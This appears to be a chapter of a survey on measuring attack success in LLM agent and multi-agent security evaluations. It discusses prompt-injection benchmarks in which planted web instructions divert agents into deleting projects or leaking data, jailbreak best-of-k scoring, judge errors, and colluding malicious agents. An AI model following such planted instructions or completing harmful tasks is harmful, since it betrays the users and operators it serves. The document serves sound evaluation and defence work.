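*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by reporting two rates. The benchmark puts a web agent on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a forum. The agent has an ordinary task, such as commenting on a post, and the attacker has planted an instruction on the page, such as one to delete the user's project. The benchmark combines each of 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two wordings, for 84 cases.

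The intermediate rate is the share of runs in which GPT-4o judged, from the agent's reasoning and actions, that the agent turned away from the user's task. The end-to-end rate is the share in which the attacker's goal was achieved, which a program checks in the final state of the website. If every completed attack also registered as a diversion, dividing the end-to-end rate by the intermediate rate gives the share of diverted runs in which the agent completed the attack.

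| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | Completed, out of those diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text of the page only | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard setup | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| o1, rules in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| o1, rules in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% |

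The attacks diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often got lost before finishing the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The agents were poor at web tasks in general. Without any attack, they succeeded on between 2% and 21% of ordinary tasks from the same two sites.

The two rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a defence works. An instruction hierarchy is training that teaches a model to rank instructions from its developer and user above text from a web page. Of 84 attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed two without the hierarchy and none with it, but diversions rose from 29 to 45. With the hierarchy, the agent completed the user's own task in only 29.8% of the attacked runs, compared with 75.0% in the standard setup, so it may have completed no attacks simply because it struggled to do anything. The two setups differed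 in other ways, including how the agent called its tools, so the differences in results are not due to the hierarchy alone.

For o1, the two measures differ in the opposite direction. Moving the rules from the system message to the developer message cut diversions by about a third, from 72 runs to 49, but completed attacks only fell from 14 to 13, so the change would have barely helped an operator concerned about deleted projects.

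### How much of the low rate is due to weak attacks?

Evtimov and colleagues argue that the agents' limited abilities held the attackers back more than the quality of the attacks did. Later studies of web agents dispute this. *MUZZLE* (2026), which searches for attacks automatically, reports that its attacks reached the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for the fixed wording from *WASP*. The comparison favours *MUZZLE* because it used only goals for which *MUZZLE* already had a confirmed attack. Still, the agents could complete those goals, so a lack of ability cannot explain the low success rate of the *WASP* wording.

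Weak attacks also leave little for a defence to improve. *ceLLMate* (2025), which restricts what a browser agent may do, criticises the *WASP* attacks for not stressing defences. Its own test replaces the agent with a script that carries out the necessary steps, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The defence blocked all 12 attempts. Twelve is a small number, but this result is more informative than one where attacks fail because the agent cannot carry them out.

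*Prismata* (2026), another defence for web agents, had the same limitation. On one *WASP* test, the attack succeeded once without the defence and never with it. In its main tests, attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time without the defence and 0.7% with it. *Prismata* also reports a defence success rate of 93.1% for these tests, which counts only attacks that the defence removed or weakened. An attack can also fail because the agent happens to ignore it. If the two rates have the same denominator, about 6% of attacks failed without the defence playing any part.

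### Harm that disappears before the run ends

A completed action can also be undone. Liu and colleagues observed agents that carried out the attacker's instruction, then noticed that a file was missing and restored it without being asked. Whether such a run counts as a successful attack depends on when the tester checks the result.

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight web agents on nine simulated websites, using programs that read the state of each site directly. It counts an attack as successful only if the unauthorised change happened during the run and is still in effect at the end. A separate check records a near-miss if the change happened but is no longer in effect by then. This rule suits a changed account setting, although an attacker could have used the account before the setting was restored. It suits a mailed customer list less well, because the recipient keeps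 the list whatever the agent does afterwards. Testers should count irreversible actions when they happen.

Huang and colleagues also record how often agents click a planted button or link, before any harm has occurred. Agents clicked pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the pop-ups led to lasting unauthorised changes in only 17.1%. The researchers consider a click relevant to security even when the attack then fails, because it may take the agent to attacker-controlled pages and expose it to more malicious content.

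The newer models had higher attack success rates than click rates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked the planted element in 1.9% of runs, but the attack success rate was 15.2%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 4.1% and 9.7%. The click rate covers only attacks through web pages, while the success rate also includes attacks that add text to the user's own instruction, which succeeded about a third of the time against both models. The two rates would have to cover the same cases to show how many attacks fail between one stage and the next.

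### Categories instead of a single rate

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, keep the stages apart by sorting each run into a category. They gave harmful requests to single agents and to several multi-agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, and used a four-level scale from earlier work by Tur and colleagues. At level 1 the system refuses at once, and at level 2 it begins to comply and then refuses. At level 3 it takes harmful actions but does not finish the task, and at level 4 it finishes. On RedCode, a benchmark of requests to run harmful code, some of the results were:

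| System | Refused at once | Refused later | Harmful but unfinished | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.0% | 3.6% | 9.9% | 62.5% |
| Magentic-One, central coordinator | 2.6% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 83.7% |
| LangGraph, central coordinator | 8.1% | 3.8% | 34.9% | 52.8% |
| LangGraph, no central coordinator | 5.5% | 29.2% | 40.7% | 24.5% |

If only completed harmful tasks count, LangGraph with a central coordinator is safer than the single agent, with a rate of 52.8% against 62.5%. Counting unfinished harmful runs as well reverses the order, with LangGraph at 87.7% and the single agent at 72.4%, because the single agent refused about twice as often. The LangGraph system mostly got further into the harmful task and then failed at it. Some of the study's numbers are unreliable, since the four levels for one framework on a different benchmark add up to 113%, and the Magentic-One row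 here adds up to only 96.6%. The rows for the single agent and LangGraph are sounder, adding up to 100% and 99.6%.

The scale shows how far a run got but not which agent let it get there, so Arora and colleagues added a second classification, called DHARMA. A language model reads the record of each run and sorts it by who objected and what happened next. The planner may stop the task, object and be ignored, or fail to produce a valid plan while the system carries on. If the planner doesn't object, an agent further down may stop the task or object and be ignored. If no agent objects, the run counts as "unmitigated execution". A separate category covers technical errors.

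Two runs with the same final result can fall into different categories. In a Magentic-One run, the planner recognised the malicious intent, but the agent that did the work had received only its own small instruction and carried it out. In a LangGraph run on the same request, the planner did not recognise the intent. The first agent refused, but the coordinator then passed the task to another agent, which completed it. Both runs are at level 4, but the first calls for a rule that stops the run when the planner gives a warning, and the second for a rule against passing a refused task to another agent.

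On SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful web tasks, no agent objected in 66.4% of Magentic-One runs, but the system completed the harmful task in only 33.6%. In many runs, therefore, the task failed even though no agent tried to prevent it, much as in *WASP*. Arora and colleagues attribute the missing objections to the coordinator, which sends the web agent commands such as "click button" without explaining their purpose.

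The categories also show differences that a single rate would hide. With GPT-4o, LangGraph's planner stopped 78.7% of the requests in AgentHarm, a set of explicitly harmful tasks, and the other agents stopped 4.7%. With a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, the planner stopped 42.5% and the others 37.8%. The share of runs in which no agent objected was almost the same, at 15.8% with GPT-4o and 15.0% with Qwen3. Replacing one of the later agents with a simple tool would therefore remove little protection from the GPT-4o system but possibly a great deal from the Qwen3 one. A language model classified the runs, so these figures include its errors.

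### Early warning or false alarm

The main argument for a low threshold is that agents improve. The probability of a completed attack is

$$\Pr(\text{completed})=\Pr(\text{diverted})\times\Pr(\text{completed}\mid\text{diverted})$$

Suppose an attack diverts the consultancy's system in half of all runs, and a diverted system finishes the attacker's task 4% of the time. The attacker's task is then completed in 2% of all runs, and the firm might decide that it has no problem. If it then installs a more capable model that is just as easy to divert but finishes the task 40% of the time once diverted, the completion rate rises to 20%. The firm could have seen this risk before the change by measuring the diversion rate. The *WASP* results are consistent with this pattern, since o1 was the most capable agent on ordinary tasks and also completed the most attacks.

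Low thresholds also produce more successes, which makes a defence's effect easier to detect. In 84 runs, a defence that halves a 2% success rate would reduce the expected number of successes from about 1.7 to 0.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Halving a 60% rate would reduce it from about 50 to 25.

But an early warning is only useful if the early event leads to the later one. The models that translated harmful requests back into English had an attack success rate of 96% when scored by keywords, but a better model that understood the request might have refused it. Diversion predicts harm more directly because the agent has already begun to act for the attacker, though a capable agent may still realise its mistake and return to the user's task. A firm that already runs the system needs to know how often customer data is sent outside the firm, which it can learn only by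 measuring completed actions.

A tester who prefers the high threshold can still check whether a low attack success rate reflects resistance or incompetence by having the legitimate user request the same steps. If the consultancy's writer agent can attach a file and mail it to a new address when the client asks, but doesn't do so in response to a planted instruction, the system has resisted the attack. If it fails both times, the 0% attack success rate is not evidence of safety, and she should repeat the test whenever the firm changes the model.

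## When does a failed task count as a successful attack?

An attack can fail to achieve its goal and still keep the agent from finishing the user's task. In *WASP*, the GPT-4o-mini agent with an instruction hierarchy had an attack success rate of 0%, but under attack it left 70.2% of the user's tasks unfinished, compared with 25.0% for the standard setup. Counting every unfinished task as a successful attack would make the agent with the instruction hierarchy look far less safe than the standard one, although its attack success rate makes it look slightly safer.

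The consultancy's false bankruptcy report also scored zero, but it may have been exactly what the attacker wanted if he was a rival of the supplier.

### Any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer

An untargeted attack aims to make the system produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) measured both in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. In their systems, a manager agent splits a task into subtasks, gives each one to a group of ten agents with the same role, and combines the ten responses. For each attacked task, two agents in one group work for the attacker and send back false responses.

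The tests cover 500 tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news, each with a reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the manager's final solution. An untargeted attack succeeds if that solution deviates in meaning from the reference, and a targeted attack succeeds if it is equivalent to the attacker's false solution. On the news tasks, the attack had an untargeted success rate of 61% and a targeted success rate of 49% against a manager that only summarises the responses. The attacker in that test did not know the honest agents' responses, how the manager combines them, or which model the manager runs on.

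*Data Agents Under Attack*, which tests agents that answer questions from company databases, accepts only the targeted kind. Its 10% rule uses the relative error

$$\text{RE}=\frac{|\hat v-v^*|}{v^*}$$

where v̂ is the figure the agent reports and v* is the attacker's false figure. The distance from the true figure plays no part. One of the systems, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database and reported 0. Its relative error was then exactly 100%, so the attack failed. Under an untargeted rule the same run would be a success for the attacker, although the planted data had no effect on it.

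The targeted rule can also count a correct answer as a successful attack. If true revenue is 100 and the attacker wants the agent to report 108, the correct answer is 7.4% below the target, which is close enough to count. A tester can prevent this by choosing false figures far from the true ones.

Studies that look only for harmful content or forbidden actions would not count any of these cases as successful attacks. A wrong revenue figure is not harmful content, and the agent may have reported it without taking any forbidden action.

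### The similarity score beside the rate

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how far an answer moved, so Wang and colleagues also report what they call the attack success value (ASV). A separate model turns each solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. With y as the final solution, y* as the reference and y^tar as the attacker's choice, the scores for one task are

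$$\text{ASV}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac{1-\cos(y,y^*)}{2}\qquad \text{ASV}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{1+\cos(y,y^{\text{tar}})}{2}$$

The results for the education tasks show why neither is a rate, though both are easy to mistake for one because they lie between 0 and 1. DecentLLMs is an existing method in which several models grade the agents' responses and the manager takes the best one. Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, SecMAS, picks the response most similar to a large subset of the others, on the assumption that most agents are honest. The attack rows show their strongest attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

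| | Untargeted rate | Untargeted score | Targeted rate | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs, no attack | 0% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.65 |
| DecentLLMs, attack | 93% | 0.30 | 84% | 0.86 |
| SecMAS, no attack | 0% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.66 |
| SecMAS, attack | 0% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.65 |

The targeted score is 0.65 or 0.66 even without an attack, because a correct solution and a false one to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which here gives them a cosine of about 0.3. The untargeted score, by contrast, rises only to 0.30 when 93% of the solutions are wrong, because its maximum requires a cosine of −1. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of 0.50 can already mean a substantial deviation.

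The scores can show how much an attack changes the result from the no-attack value, which was by 0.22 for the untargeted attack and 0.21 for the targeted one. But a few complete successes can leave the average almost unchanged. A weaker attack on the same DecentLLMs system achieved its target in 5% of tasks, but the targeted score stayed at 0.65. Similarity is also a poor test of correctness when two answers differ only in a digit or a "not".

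The zeros in the no-attack rows mean that the system solved every task when nobody attacked it, so a wrong answer under attack is very probably due to the attack. Most systems make mistakes even without an attack, but these tasks may have been unusually easy for the agents, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference solutions, Claude Opus 5 checked those solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the six models that the agents could run on.

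### From 80% to 50%

Suppose the consultancy's system answers 100 questions about suppliers. It gets 80 right when nobody attacks it and 50 right under attack. A tester can describe the damage in four ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 50 wrong of 100 | 50% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80 − 50 | 30 points |
| Relative drop | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |
| Solved questions that flip to wrong | 30 to 50 of 80 | 37.5% to 62.5% |

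Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 questions wrong without an attacker and 50 wrong with one. A study that counts every wrong answer as a successful attack would report a 50% attack success rate, but by the same definition the rate would be 20% with no attack.

The relative drop removes that starting error, and it can reverse a ranking. If a second system's accuracy falls from 40% to 20%, it loses only 20 points, fewer than the first, but that is half of its accuracy. It looks worst of all by error under attack, at 80%, mainly because its accuracy was already low before the attack.

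The flip rate, in the last row, is the only measure that depends on what happened to each question. To calculate it, the tester needs to run the same questions with and without the attack and record every result, because the two totals don't show how many answers flipped. The system got 20 questions wrong without the attack, so at most 20 of its 50 correct answers under attack can be to those questions. Between 30 and 50 of the original 80 correct answers therefore stayed correct, and the other 30 to 50 flipped. If 45 stayed correct, then 35 flipped and five previously wrong answers became correct, which gives a flip rate of 35 out of 80, or 43.8%.

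Writing n₁₀ for questions that go from right to wrong, n₀₁ for those that go from wrong to right, and n₁₁ for those that are right both times, out of n questions, the relation is

$$\text{drop}=\frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}$$

The drop in correct answers is a net figure, so an attack that makes 35 right answers wrong and accidentally corrects five wrong ones produces the same drop as an attack that makes 30 right answers wrong and corrects none. The five corrections do not help the clients whose answers became wrong.

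Flip rates also need their own baseline, because language models' answers vary from run to run. If the consultancy repeats the unattacked test and again gets 80 right, eight of the original 80 may now be wrong and eight others right. The flip rate would then be 10% with no attacker, even though the total is unchanged. The 43.8% should be compared with that 10%.

### Stalled, slow or expensive

An attacker may only want to stop a system from delivering an answer or make it use excessive resources. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems in which a planner agent directs an executor agent, treats this as one of three attack goals. A resource-exhaustion attack succeeds if the run times out or exceeds the maximum number of retries. A harmful-action attack succeeds if the intended action happens, and a privacy attack succeeds if the sensitive information leaks.

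PEAR contains 40 attack tasks for each goal, spread over banking, Slack, travel and office work, and the researchers ran each set five times. These are the success rates when the attacker simply submits the task as a user:

| Planner and executor | Harmful action | Privacy leak | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 81.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 82.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
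| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 85.0% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for both | 87.0% | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.0% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash for both | 83.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The three columns shouldn't be averaged into one rate, because a timeout and a leaked bank record are very different outcomes, even though both count as successes. The exhaustion column also depends on the testers' limits. Dong and colleagues explain that larger models are more likely to time out because they compute more and reason at greater length. The Gemini rows fit this explanation, but the GPT rows provide no test of it because all three are already at 100%. A slow model would also hit the same limit more often on ordinary work, and doubling the time allowed might lower the rate without any change in the system.

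A timeout rule can also miss the damage. One of PEAR's exhaustion goals is to fill a calendar with an overwhelming number of entries. If a fast system adds them all within the time limit, the rule would count the attack as a failure, even though the calendar is unusable.

Dong and colleagues recognised part of this problem and left exhaustion out of their prompt injection tests. Injected text increases time and retries by itself, so they judged that counting timeouts would measure attack success inaccurately. Elsewhere they write that they monitor the change in computing efficiency, a different measure that would need a normal run for comparison.

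*Data Agents Under Attack* makes that comparison. For each attack meant to waste resources, it divides the tokens used (the units of text a model processes) and the running time by those of a harmless request on the same database and system. The larger of the two ratios is the amplification, and the attack succeeds if it passes five. The study then tested how much depends on the five. The next table averages its four resource attacks, with 25 attempts each, on four open-source systems:

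| System | At least 2 times | At least 5 times | At least 10 times | At least 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 39% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| DB-GPT | 61% | 34% | 13% | 3% |
| DeepAnalyze | 72% | 41% | 25% | 8% |
| LAMBDA | 78% | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| All four | 62.5% | 29.5% | 16.3% | 6.8% |

The same 400 attempts yield 250 successes at the lowest cutoff and 27 at the highest. The study concludes that its findings do not depend on a single cutoff, and DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA are indeed the two most exposed systems at every cutoff. However, their order changes. LAMBDA is more exposed at two and twenty times, DeepAnalyze is slightly more exposed at five, and they tie at ten.

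The choice of cutoff matters much less for the false figures. When the study required answers to be within 1% of the attacker's number instead of 20%, the success rate across all four systems fell only from 34.5% to 26.8%. An agent probably either adopts the planted figure or ignores it, so few answers fall near the cutoff. Costs have no such gap between success and failure, so any cutoff for them is partly arbitrary.

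A ratio also doesn't measure how much money the operator loses. An attack that raises the cost of a request from one cent to six cents counts as a success, while one that raises it from $2 to $9 does not, even though the operator loses $7 instead of five cents.

PEAR's rule and the fivefold rule give nearly the same result for one attack on LAMBDA that triggers very resource-intensive database queries. Eight of 25 attempts (32%) ran past the 30-minute limit, and nine (36%) reached five times the normal resource use. The rules can differ when normal work is slow. If an ordinary request takes ten minutes, a run cut off at 30 minutes has taken only three times as long, so it counts as a timeout but fails the fivefold test unless it also used far more tokens.

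Two commercial services in the study, Databricks and BigQuery, don't expose the token counts and running times needed to calculate the ratio. The study still reports success rates for resource attacks on them, up to 80% on Databricks, but it is unclear how the fivefold rule was applied there.

In a multi-agent system, the tester must also decide what has to stall for an attack to succeed. Dong and colleagues cite *CORBA*, a 2025 paper on blocking attacks that spread from agent to agent, as an example of attacks that inflate token use with long or repetitive messages. Suppose such an attack silences four of ten agents and the other six finish the task on time. The attack succeeds if the tester counts blocked agents but fails if she counts blocked runs. If she measures token use, the result depends on how much the four agents wrote before they stopped.

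Timeouts are therefore among the events that these studies classify least consistently. A careless tester might count the consultancy's 20 timed-out runs as failed attacks, but under PEAR's exhaustion rule they would all be successes.

### When is a failure a security failure?

The argument for counting failed tasks as successful attacks is that security engineers have long protected a system's integrity and availability as well as the confidentiality of its data. A false bankruptcy report damages integrity, and a system that hangs for 30 minutes is unavailable. If an attack success rate ignored both, a system could score as secure even if any outsider could switch it off.

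The argument against counting a failed task as a successful attack is that every system makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a protected property or boundary that the study has named. They say a complete description of the threat must name both that property and the party it protects. An agent that adds up a column wrongly has failed at its job, but it hasn't necessarily breached security. It would be a breach if a firm had guaranteed that text from outside websites can't alter the figures in a briefing, and a web page altered one.

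This rule is hard to apply to resource attacks, which *Data Agents Under Attack* defines as attacks that waste tokens or time "while breaking no policy". If nobody has set a spending limit, such an attack violates no stated property. Once an operator sets one, say 50,000 tokens per request, the dispute over cutoffs largely disappears for that operator, because the limit is based on what the firm can afford rather than on the tester's choice of five.

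A property can also be too broad. If it is "the system answers correctly", every ordinary mistake becomes a security failure again. The setup of Wang and colleagues suggests a narrower property, that the final solution should stay correct if up to two agents in a group of ten lie. This property is testable and has a clear range. SecMAS requires its operator to set how many malicious agents it should tolerate. With two malicious agents present, it was vulnerable when set to tolerate one and withstood them when set to tolerate two or more.

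A property of this kind doesn't depend on why the two agents are wrong. Research on resilience to faulty agents, including a 2024 study by Huang and others that Dong and colleagues cite for its work on network structure, addresses the same question without requiring an attacker. An agent with a broken tool and an agent under hostile control can send the manager the same false response, and the final solution will be equally wrong. The difference mainly affects how often this happens, since a broken tool doesn't choose the moment or the response that would do the most damage.

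### What a run without an attacker can settle

Running the same system on the same tasks without an attack shows how often it fails anyway. In PEAR, a system with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner and either Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks. If every failed task counted as a successful attack, this system would have an attack success rate of about 70% without being attacked.

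The definition of attack success could even reverse the measured link between capability and risk. Dong and colleagues report that, within a model family, the systems that do better on ordinary tasks also carry out more of the attacker's harmful actions and leaks. Their example is weak evidence, because one system completes 72% of ordinary tasks with 82.5% attack success, the other completes about 70% with 81.0%, and the difference in attack success is within the reported error. The pattern is still plausible, because a capable agent is good at following any instruction, but the same agent would tend to look safer if attack success were measured by failed tasks.

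The baseline without an attack has to use the same configuration as the attacked system. When the researchers took away the agents' memory of earlier steps, the system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro went from completing 54.8% of ordinary tasks to 24.5%, a relative drop of 55% with no attacker. A study that restricts memory as a defence and compares the attacked system with the original one would count some of the damage from the defence as damage from the attack. One baseline run may also be too few. A system running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.0% with a reported error of about seven points, so a drop of five points could be due to chance.

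Even a good baseline doesn't show why failures increased. An attack adds text, and a longer input may slow or confuse the agents regardless of its content. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, the tester needs a third condition that puts harmless text of similar length in the same place. If the consultancy's system answers 80 questions correctly on clean web pages, 70 with harmless extra paragraphs and 50 with the attacker's, then ten of the 30 lost answers are due to the extra reading. The client loses all 30, but a filter for malicious instructions could recover at most about 20.

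The baseline also does not show whether the failure depends on there being several agents. To test this, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a version that lacks the relevant interaction, provided the protected property still makes sense there. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying group size. With one agent per group, the untargeted and targeted attacks both succeeded every time, because the manager used the malicious agent's response directly. Success rates were slightly lower with larger groups. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker controlled all of a one-agent group but only a fifth of the larger ones. Even so, the additional agents gave some protection in that system, which a comparison of attacked and unattacked runs would not have shown.

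## How do judges, repeated attempts and the choice of cases change the figure?

Two testers can agree on what counts as a successful attack and still report very different rates for the same system. The consultancy's eight leaks were 8% of all tries, but they covered six goals, which is 30% of goals if one success in five tries is enough. If all five tries must succeed, the rate is 0%, because eight successes across six goals leave at most three for any one goal.

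### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods had given one method far more attempts than the other. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the paper's researchers collected eight responses to each harmful request under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge assessed only that response. For GCG, they collected and judged one response per request.

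If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 1% and k at 392, this gives 98%. A method that works once in 100 responses could therefore score 98% under the first rule and 1% under the second, so we can't tell from the reported rates of 89% and 31% which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored GCG on the best of 392 of the 500 versions of each request that it produces as it runs.

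Converting a best-of-k rate into a single-try rate requires the results for each request. Suppose 20% of single responses succeed. If every request has a 20% chance, almost every one will succeed at least once in 49 tries. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 20% however many times the tester tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own test of 100 harmful requests. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under nearly all model settings, but the best-of-49 rate was higher under settings that made the model's answers more varied. Those settings lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These small increases can raise the best-of-49 rate because a request with a 2% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49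 tries.

Repeated attempts can account for much of a jailbreak method's apparent success. A large comparison by Chu and others gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but gave the baseline, the unmodified request, only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31% and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% is not strictly comparable with the earlier scores, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on that model.

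An equal number of tries doesn't mean equal effort either. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, estimate that GCG runs the model 256,000 times by default to prepare one request, then needs one response from the target. PAIR, another attack method, needs up to 60 responses. An attacker with a private copy of the model would care about computing time, while one attacking a public service may care more about how many requests they can send before the operator notices.

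In a multi-agent system, one run can also contain several tries, as when the LangGraph coordinator passed a refused task to another agent. If three agents received the task in turn and each had an independent 20% chance of complying, the task would go through in 48.8% of runs. These extra tries are part of how the system works, unlike k, which the tester chooses, so they belong in the system's attack success rate.

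### Success on every try

A tester can also require the attack to work every time. The probability that all k tries succeed is pᵏ, which moves in the opposite direction as k grows:

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100.0% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 100.0% | 90.4% |

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that a jailbreak should have to work repeatedly to count as a success, because one that worked once may have been lucky. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open models and counted a success only if the judge returned k harmful verdicts in a row. The judges were versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels text as harmful or safe. Raising k from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations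 they tried, but did not change how the methods ranked. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop seems to come from the judge, however. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero, the rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. If the attacks had worked only some of the time, the rate should still have fallen. The ten verdicts therefore probably measure how consistently the judge labels a response rather than how reliably the attack works.

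Requiring ten verdicts to agree can also discard real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. At the highest judge temperature, the ten-verdict rate for one method was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero. Elsewhere the paper describes this 54-point gap as inflation of the single-verdict rate, which is a different claim from saying that the ten-verdict rate misses real successes. Some tests used only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

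*DUMA-Bench* applies the all-tries rule to the defending agent. Its 35 tasks put an agent in an environment with tools and planted threats, such as a poisoned email or a malicious note from a collaborator. The agent either works alone or talks with a simulated user who can influence what happens. Across 14 models, the attack success rate was 26.9% without the user and 41.1% with one. The setting with a user also differs in other ways, including the number of turns, so the difference is not due to the user alone.

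The benchmark's reliability measure, passᵏ, estimates the probability that the agent withstands all of k tries. If it withstood c of n runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}}^{\,k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The passᵏ score estimates the chance that an agent withstands all k attempts. An agent that withstands four runs out of five scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and 0% for k = 5. If an attacker needs only one success in k attempts, the attack success rate (best-of-k) is 1 − passᵏ.

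In a test on some of the models, with the simulated user present, pass¹ was 72.2% and pass⁵ was 59.6%, so an attacker would succeed 27.8% of the time with one try and 40.4% with five. If every task had the same 27.8% risk for every model, at least one of five tries would succeed 80.4% of the time. The actual increase is much smaller because the failures cluster in the same tasks and models, while other combinations resist every attempt.

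Repeated runs show how much a rate varies by chance, even when the tester doesn't build them into the criterion. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested single command-line agents that use "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and files. Attackers had tampered with the skills or the files around them. When Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 cases three times with the same agent, the attack succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them, an average of 43.9%. If one successful run in three were enough to count a case as a success, the rate would be at least 48.3%, and if all three had to succeed, it would be at most 41.7%.

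### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

A judge makes two kinds of error, and they push the rate in opposite directions. It can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. With α as the true attack success probability, real successes contribute TPR × α to the measured rate and failed attacks contribute FPR × (1 − α), so for one response per request

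$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases for both. The expected attack success rate is nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These four figures determine the judge's error rates, which work out as follows per 100 attacks:

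| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. Reporting 80% accuracy on both systems would not reveal this difference, and neither would using the same judge for both.

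If the tester knows the two error rates for each system, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system B this is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, the same as for system A. The correction fails if the judge is no better than chance, because TPR and FPR are then equal and the measured rate doesn't depend on α. This may be a practical concern, since Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwinn and others in which AI judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial safety tests.

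False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be under a good defence. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a defence cuts the true attack success rate from 40% to 2%. The measured rate falls from 39% to 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the remaining "successes" are false positives. With this judge, even a perfect defence would have a measured rate of 5%.

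Published studies suggest that judges' errors differ between systems and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also cite evidence that some jailbreaks make a model produce confused, invented answers that judges wrongly count as successes, which makes those attacks look more effective than they are.

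### Judging the record of several agents

The record of a multi-agent run is harder to judge than one reply because it is longer and includes messages whose meaning depends on who wrote them and what that agent was allowed to do. The record can also quote the attack. If the consultancy's planner warns the writer about a web page by quoting its instruction to mail out the customer list, a careless judge may mark the warning as a violation.

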